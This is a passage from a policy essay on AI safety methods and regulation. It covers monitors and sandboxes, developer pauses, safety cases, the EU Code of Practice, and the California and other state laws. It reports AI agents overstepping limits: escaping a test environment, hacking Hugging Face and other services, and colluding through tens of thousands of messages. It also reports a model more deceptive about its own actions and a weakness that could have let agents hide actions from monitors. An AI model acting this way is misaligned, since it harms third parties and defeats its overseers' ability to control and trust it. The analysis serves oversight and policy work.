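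The assumption that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently is doubtful. A model skilled enough to break out of the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor. Both layers would then fail on the same attempts, and the developer would have much less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

OpenAI's monitor relies on more than written reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that first runs probes, much like those in Gemini, at every token. These pass suspicious cases to increasingly expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors. That is a large overhead for an extra layer, so the company has a financial reason to find out how much each part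 contributes.

OpenAI also offered evidence that the monitor is less necessary for Astra than it was for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol did. If those flags depend partly on what a model writes, some of the drop could be because the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's misconduct. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and 40% of Astra's would produce half as many flags for Astra even if both models behaved equally badly.

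Tests that look at actions avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Because the results vary so much between tests, Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test is a weak reason to relax the monitoring.

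### Repairing a monitor and testing the repair

OpenAI has also rebuilt a monitor after pausing internal use of a model designed for long tasks. Before redeploying the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

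In one of the missed cases, the model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began searching other machines. It connected to several that belonged to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to access colleagues' machines. A stricter reviewer could have counted this as an attempted breach, though OpenAI may be right that it did little harm.

Replaying old incidents is a sensible minimum because it shows whether the repaired safeguard would have caught them. It is weaker evidence of whether the safeguard would catch new kinds of misconduct.

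After some failures, wider coverage matters more than a better detector. Before August 2026, OpenAI monitored mainly its internal deployments and most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every use of tools in training and testing. It later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the worst incident of that summer if they had been applied.

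### Restricting the model

In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name the other four. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

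OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

Meanwhile, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

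The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the gap as a configuration error. A week later OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

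| | After Hugging Face | After 20 September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An attack by agents under test, and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | A research model reached the internet during training | Poor results in alignment tests |
| What OpenAI stopped | Some uses of code and tools, two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | The planned public release |
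| What it required or planned next | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment standards. The largest run restarted on 28 August | Attacks on its own defences, repairs and a ban on live internet access. Training resumed on 1 October | More training from the same base model to create later versions |

Monitoring partly worked in the September incident. The system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this was such an alert, the response took about two hours longer than the rules allowed, a delay that a better detector would not have prevented.

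Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

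METR and Redwood Research separately reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches. OpenAI therefore both set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them.

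OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is different because no incident forced it. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

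Alignment tests are unproven, but this matters less when a model fails one. A deceptive model might pass by hiding its behaviour, but it has no obvious reason to fake a failure. A developer can therefore reasonably hold back a model that fails a test, even if passing that test alone would not be enough to justify release.

Timing also helped, since withdrawing an unreleased model doesn't interrupt anyone's work. OpenAI could also keep the base model and try again.

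### Changing the promise

OpenAI's delay of Astra followed a pattern set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three contained conditions for halting when protections are inadequate.

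Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

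The reasoning behind such a condition is that a pause does little good if a less careful rival takes over. Suppose a careful developer is about to finish a powerful model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A pause to improve the safeguards would reduce this to 1%, but a rival whose model carries a 15% risk might finish first. If x is the chance that the rival overtakes, and only the first model matters, the risk after a pause is

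15% × x + 1% × (1 − x).

Pausing raises the risk to 9.4% if the developer has a 60% chance of being overtaken, but lowers it to 2.4% if the chance is 10%. Pausing lowers the risk only when that chance is below about 29%, so a rule that depends on the developer's lead makes sense on these assumptions.

The newsletter Transformer ran the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics can reply that every developer may see itself as the careful one. The condition also fails when it is most needed, because if two developers are level and both have this rule, neither has a significant lead and neither pauses, however bad their safeguards are. Outsiders cannot easily predict when the rule will apply, because "significant" is a matter of judgement. A promise that developers can drop under competition is also less useful as a model for regulation, which the Carnegie Endowment gives as one of the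 main purposes of such commitments.

That was premature, since OpenAI paused twice in the following months. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Companies can evidently slow down without a binding pledge, but OpenAI's pauses were brief and came after something had gone wrong.

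The condition in Anthropic's policy also supports restraint when the company is ahead. In September, the blogger thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic's newest model gave it a clear enough lead that it could hold back further releases at the top of its range for a while.

A common rule would reduce the competitive problem. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed shared standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before their models cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, explains that the requirements for crossing the first level would focus on how well models can be monitored, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

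The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. That is awkward for a rule about monitorability, since monitors read that reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

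### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's more detailed September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases.

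*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already described safety cases as a way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Making the case earlier makes sense after Hugging Face, because a model can do damage before its release. It also partly answers the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers leave their safety arguments until shortly before release. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for putting the model to use.

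OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block further training. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the training run, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家. The run would pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, which would address the slow response on 20 September.

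The managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also give them a reason to describe an incident as minor. The reviewers named in the report, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, all work for the developer, so their veto only partly provides the independent challenge that the Nimrod's safety case lacked.

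A developer can include an unproven method in a safety case if it states precisely how much the argument depends on that method. For a monitor like Astra's, the developer could report the catch rate in ordinary tests and, separately, the rate when testers tell the model to hide what it is doing. If the second rate is low, the safety case should rely on the monitor to catch only careless misconduct, not deliberate concealment. The developer would then have to show that another measure, such as cutting the training system off from the internet, is enough to contain a model that hides its actions.

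The number of tests limits what the developer can claim in the case. If a model never evades the monitor in 300 independent attempts, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate of evasion is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no evasions in 300 attempts only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no evasions. Both results apply only to the version of the model and the kinds of evasion tested, so the developer needs to run new tests after further training or a change in design.

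The developer could also state in the safety case which result would end its reliance on the method. OpenAI's overview of Astra reports a decline in monitorability but doesn't give a level at which the company would have held the model back. If the safety case set such a level, reviewers would know before the results came in which results would require them to stop the run.

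## How regulators write rules for methods nobody has proved

If a legislature had passed a law in 2024 requiring AI developers to inspect their models with sparse autoencoders, the law would have looked well informed. A year later, it would have made companies use a tool that did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts. A law requiring only "adequate monitoring" would not have become outdated as quickly, but careless companies could have called almost any monitor adequate, and careful ones would not have known when they had done enough.

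A rule that names a method is easy to check but slow to change. If the method has a 30% chance each year of being overtaken by a better one, it has a 51% chance of being out of date within two years.

Regulators have tried to set meaningful duties without naming specific methods. The European Union asks developers to keep up with the state of the art. California will approve outside auditors who use their own methods, and the White House has settled for voluntary promises.

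### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives the details of these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as help for companies while outside bodies write technical standards, so it is partly a stopgap.

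The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes best practice from the state of the art. Best practice is whatever the providers of these models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and is the forefront of research, governance and technology. A developer's tests and risk estimates must be at least state of the art. Its safeguards must withstand attack well enough and be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

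It makes sense to be stricter about tests, because an outdated test can hide the failure of any safeguard. But methods at the forefront of research have the shortest record of working.

Recital (a) of the chapter partly addresses this. It says that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with a less advanced method. Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon or a loss of human control. The exception is narrow, because even thousands of tests without a failure cannot conclusively rule out a rare one. The exception will probably be more useful when a model is too weak to do the dangerous thing at all.

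Recital (f) is more favorable to simple methods. It counts a more efficient alternative as an advance in the state of the art, but only if the developer can demonstrate that it provides equal or better safety. Google DeepMind's linear probe would fit this description. Under recital (a) alone, a developer might have had to justify using the probe because it seemed less advanced than a sparse autoencoder.

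Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle. Where scientific data are missing or poor, developers should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. The principle covers which risks to consider and does not forbid unproven safeguards. For example, a developer that has seen its models' reasoning become less informative over three generations would struggle to claim that a fourth decline was unforeseeable.

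Measure 1.3 deals with methods that stop working. A developer must review its safety framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. The listed grounds include safeguards that have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. The review must consider the next 12 months as well as the present. If the developer changes its framework, it must record how and why and, within five business days of approving the new version, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

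### A weakened monitor under the Code

Suppose a developer uses a monitor that reads its model's written reasoning. The model attempts serious sabotage in one task in 20,000 and the monitor misses 10% of the attempts, so sabotage goes unnoticed in one task in 200,000. The developer's framework accepts up to one in 100,000, which leaves a safety margin. The next model writes down less of its reasoning, and the monitor misses 40% of attempts. If the new model attempts sabotage as often as the old one, the rate of unnoticed sabotage rises to one task in 50,000, twice the limit.

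The developer's duties begin before it releases the new model, because a likely decline is enough to trigger the review under Measure 1.3. The developer must also write a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why the risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In this example, it would no longer hold once the monitor misses 20% of attempts, because the rate then reaches the limit.

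Samwald and colleagues anticipated this kind of decline. Their list of facts that might matter to the AI Office includes a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

The developer may then proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. If it adds a sandbox that stops three-quarters of the attempts the monitor misses, the rate falls back to one in 200,000. But the more the developer's argument depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including under attack and taking into account how its effectiveness might change. Here that should mean testing the monitor and the sandbox together.

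If the monitor weakens only after release, the developer has to update its report within a reasonable time. If it weakens because the developer deliberately changed the model, the update must come before the changed version goes on the market.

The developer can keep the weakened monitor as one layer, as OpenAI did, as long as it claims only the protection the monitor still gives.

However, the developer supplies nearly every number in this process. If its staged tests suggest that the monitor misses 10% of attempts when the true figure is 40%, the developer has no grounds for an early review and may not discover the problem until something goes wrong.

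### Who decides what is state of the art

Nobody keeps an official list of state-of-the-art methods, so the developer makes the first judgement about what qualifies. If the AI Office asks, the developer must be able to justify choosing a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

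Best practice depends on what the providers themselves accept. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the safety duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a group that small, a few companies could keep a mediocre method as best practice just by continuing to use it, but a university or a start-up can change the state of the art by publishing something better.

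The Code is less clear about how a method leaves the state of the art, because it has no procedure for removing one. The closest provision requires companies to update the Model Report when new developments suggest that a risk assessment is materially inaccurate. Such developments include a large improvement in testing methods, or evidence that existing tests do not reflect real-world behaviour. A negative result like the one Google DeepMind published on sparse autoencoders could therefore oblige other companies to reconsider their own safety arguments.

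The AI Office can enforce this only if its staff know the research. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs asked for a review about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance in between. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development, and called for a dedicated foresight unit and a safety team of 100. An understaffed office will usually have to accept the developer's view of what is state of the art.

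The main objection to such codes is lock-in, meaning that an early choice of methods becomes hard to undo. The Code mostly avoids this by listing possible safeguards as examples, so a developer need not use any particular one. They range from filtering a model's training data to techniques that give mathematical guarantees of safety, which are the aim of ARIA's programme. But examples can become expectations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. A cautious company may prefer a listed method to a better, unlisted one that it would have to defend.

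### California's outside auditors

California passed SB 813, a law on AI auditing, in September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will assess auditors and let them choose their methods. An auditor applying to become an "independent verification organisation" must tell the state's Government Operations Agency which benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for accepting auditors.

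The agency must set up procedures for revoking an auditor's designation, taking into account failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's competence or integrity. Each auditor must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods, which it can redact to protect trade secrets or public safety. The first summary is due at least a year after designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the public will learn little about these methods before 2029.

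Hiring one of these auditors is voluntary under the law, which takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Similarly, following the European Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the AI Act.

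That wording lets a court give a good audit more weight than a bad one. Suppose 70% of the developers who face such lawsuits took reasonable care, and an audit passes 95% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones. A pass then raises the chance that a developer was careful from 70% to 79%. If the audit passed only 20% of careless developers, the chance would rise to 92%. If it passed every developer, the chance would stay at 70%.

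A judge or jury will rarely have such figures and may give an official-sounding audit more weight than it deserves. But the injured person can still challenge the auditor's methods in court, which would have been pointless under the bill's first draft.

### Why the liability shield went

Under the March 2025 draft of California's SB 813, private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. Certification would have blocked claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer.

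The committee argues that a liability shield would encourage companies to do only what certification requires and then stop looking for danger. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on an extra test that lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the test saves it $3 million in damages on average. If certification blocks the claim, the test saves it nothing in damages, though it might still run the test to protect its reputation. Companies that use the software would have an even worse incentive, since they could be better off not knowing about a danger.

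Certifiers would also have competed for customers, which would have given them a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, said only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify and counted itself among them.

McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a weaker protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it as a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. An injured person could overcome this presumption with evidence. In the example above, if injured people did so half the time, the extra test would save $1.5 million and still be worth running.

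| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the tests | Effect of passing in a lawsuit | Could a certifier or auditor lose its role because its methods were obsolete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The certifier, in a plan the attorney general could not modify | Blocked most claims | Yes |
| May 2025 | The certifier, within minimum requirements | Presumption of reasonable care | Yes |
| July 2026, with proposed amendments | Mainly a state commission | Evidence only | Not a listed ground |
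| September 2026, as enacted | Each auditor proposes its own | Evidence only | Not a listed ground |

The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) indicate that the amendments of January 2026, which let a new state commission choose the certifiers, also removed the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), from later that month, gives no reason. Cost may have played a part, because the California Senate Committee on Appropriations had warned that the presumption could lead to more lawsuits, and more complicated ones. The presumption had also satisfied neither side, since lawyers for consumers still opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, whose members might have been expected to want the protection.

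Once the presumption was gone, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". That is a fair criticism of the enacted law too, since a developer may see little reason to pay for an audit that might go badly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that certification could be worth having because it creates trust among customers and government purchasers. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. If so, the final clause changes little in law, but it makes clear to companies that an audit cannot end a case.

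As the last column of the table shows, both 2025 versions let the attorney general drop a certifier if advances in technology had made its methods obsolete. The enacted law does not list this as a ground. The agency must regularly revise its requirements as technology develops, and could perhaps treat obsolete methods as a failure to follow appropriate standards. But an auditor whose tests are out of date can argue that it still does what the agency approved.

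### Illinois, New York and the shortage of auditors

AB 1405, the companion bill to California's SB 813, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In July 2026 it was still in a Senate committee, and SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The enacted text of SB 813 does not include that condition, so the state can designate auditors even without the register.

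Illinois has gone further towards compulsory audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The bill applies to large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, much as California's SB 53 requires, but they must also hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where the developer deviated and how good its internal controls are.

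Such an audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own framework, but it may not reveal that the framework relies on a weak method. If a developer promises to run a monitor and does so, the auditor can record compliance even when the monitor misses 40% of attacks. This is a form of the box-ticking objection, and it resembles the paper safety that Haddon-Cave criticised in the Nimrod inquiry.

A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would partly meet the objection. Licensed auditors would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed them. Assessing adequacy requires much more expertise than checking compliance.

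New York's RAISE Act also covers developers of frontier models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The state can use registration to see which companies to watch, but someone still has to judge whether their methods work.

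Industry groups doubt that enough people can audit AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a joint letter from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others that calls the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and says it lacks settled procedures, rules of conduct and sufficient resources. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the evidence on safety benchmarks supports their doubts. An auditor's tests are also safety methods, and many are as unproven as the safeguards they are meant to check.

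The committee's analysis treats the shortage of qualified auditors as a reason to decide who may audit and by what standards, because no profession will form without such rules. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which tests would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to try a testing regime and study the results. By June 2026 it was calling for compulsory testing before release. Under the European Code, a developer that searches properly and cannot find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

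Trying methods out is a good reply to the industry's objection only if somebody finds out which ones fail. California's agency could give applicants models in which researchers have planted a known fault, as in the hidden-goal experiment with sparse autoencoders, and see which applicants find it. The law allows such a test, because the agency writes the application rules, but does not require one.

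Lock-in is harder to avoid once states begin approving the people who certify companies. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against setting expectations too early about what the rules should be and who should do the certifying. TechNet pointed out that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes, which could leave developers with several incompatible sets of best practices.

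One supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, replied that a standing commission could keep standards up to date, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The legislature then removed the commission from the final bill but kept working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The groups will advise the agency on standards, but the agency does not have to follow their advice.

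### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

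All three approaches are partly voluntary, but companies that decline face different consequences. A company that refuses to sign the European Code must still obey the AI Act and prove its compliance in some other way. A developer that skips an audit under SB 813 gives up evidence that might help it in a lawsuit. A company that withdraws from the accord mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

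The accord does cover some companies, including Meta and Nvidia, that are not on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. Voluntary terms are also easy to change, which is an advantage while nobody knows which methods work. If the external auditors publish what they learn, the accord could give them practice before states begin to rely on them.

But if companies can easily improve a promise, they can also easily weaken it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Much will depend on who supervises the companies. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

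If one of the six companies had the weakened monitor described earlier, its auditor could tell the board committee that the monitor now misses 40% of attempts. The accord would not give anyone outside the company the legal power to make it respond, but the AI Act might if the company also offered the model in Europe.

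## What the law punishes when a safety method fails

American and European law mostly punishes misstatements, broken commitments and carelessness, and seldom punishes a developer just because a safety method did not work. For example, a developer whose monitor misses 40% of attacks has probably not broken any law, but it probably has if it tells customers that the monitor misses only 4%. The main exception is product liability, which can make even a careful company pay for an injury.

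### Two detectors of machine-written text

In January 2023 OpenAI released a free tool for judging whether a person or an AI system had written a text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that, in a set of difficult English examples, the tool caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on the tool and described it as very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because it was not accurate enough.

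A teacher can't tell from those rates alone how far to trust the tool, because that also depends on how many essays are machine-written. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, the tool would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 that people wrote, so about 24% of the 107 flagged essays would be machine-written. A teacher who punished every flagged student would be wrong about three times in four. If half of the essays were machine-written, 74% of the flags would be correct.

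Workado, an American company, sold a similar detector and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the detector could classify only academic writing accurately, although Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In testing, it was about 53% accurate on non-academic text.

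If the detector had been 98% accurate on both human- and machine-written essays, about 84% of the essays it flagged in the example would have been machine-written. At 53% accuracy on both, the share would be about 11%, barely higher than among essays picked at random.

The FTC alleged that Workado's 98% claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it at the time. The second allegation matters most for unproven safety methods, because a company that advertises a method as effective without testing it can break the law even if the method later turns out to work.

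The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may still sell the detector but can't make claims about how well it works without competent and reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order does not include a fine, but the FTC warned that each breach of a final order could cost up to $53,088.

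OpenAI's tool caught 26% of machine-written text and Workado's caught roughly half, so OpenAI's looks worse on the one measure both cases share. The comparison is rough because the test texts differed and OpenAI had set its tool to avoid false alarms. But it suggests that the FTC objected to Workado's claims and not simply to a weak detector. The agency had taken a similar position a few months earlier with Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools.

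Two cases are too few to settle the matter, especially as OpenAI released its tool for free and described it as a work in progress. If a school had wrongly expelled a student because of the tool, the published warnings might not have protected OpenAI or the school from a lawsuit.

### California's SB 53 and the incentive to promise less

California has made some of the promises in developers' safety frameworks enforceable. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and report their safety assessments before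 deploying a new model. They must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, and failing to follow one's own framework. As with the Illinois audits, a developer that runs the monitor it promised has complied, no matter how many attacks the monitor misses.

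SB 53 also has a good-faith exception. According to a California State Assembly committee, the ban on false or misleading statements does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its monitor misses 10% of attacks, when the true figure is 40%. The exception should protect the developer if it got the 10% figure from sound tests, but not if staff saw worse results and left them out. A developer that ran no tests might sincerely believe the 10% figure, but it would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

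As the committee describes it, this exception covers statements and does not mention broken promises. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by describing what it does than by promising to do it. Suppose a developer trains 50 models a year and its staff forget to switch on the monitor 2% of the time. It can expect about one violation a year if it promised in its framework to monitor every run, but it may never commit a violation if it promised monitoring "where appropriate", even if staff forget more often.

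Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits this incentive, but the reported reason was competition, and the fines are probably too small to have mattered much. The maximum fine, which legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million, is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the heaviest duties. Developers also lose credibility with customers and the press when they weaken a framework, which may hurt them more than a fine would.

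The state could reduce the incentive by setting minimum commitments for every framework. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer assesses risk thresholds and which protections it applies, but each developer decides how demanding its commitments are.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model counts if someone is killed or hurt, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls also counts. An agent that quietly breaks into another company's servers may fit neither description.

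In August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was already extending its own monitoring, so the change would mainly have affected its competitors.

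### Fines under the AI Act

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

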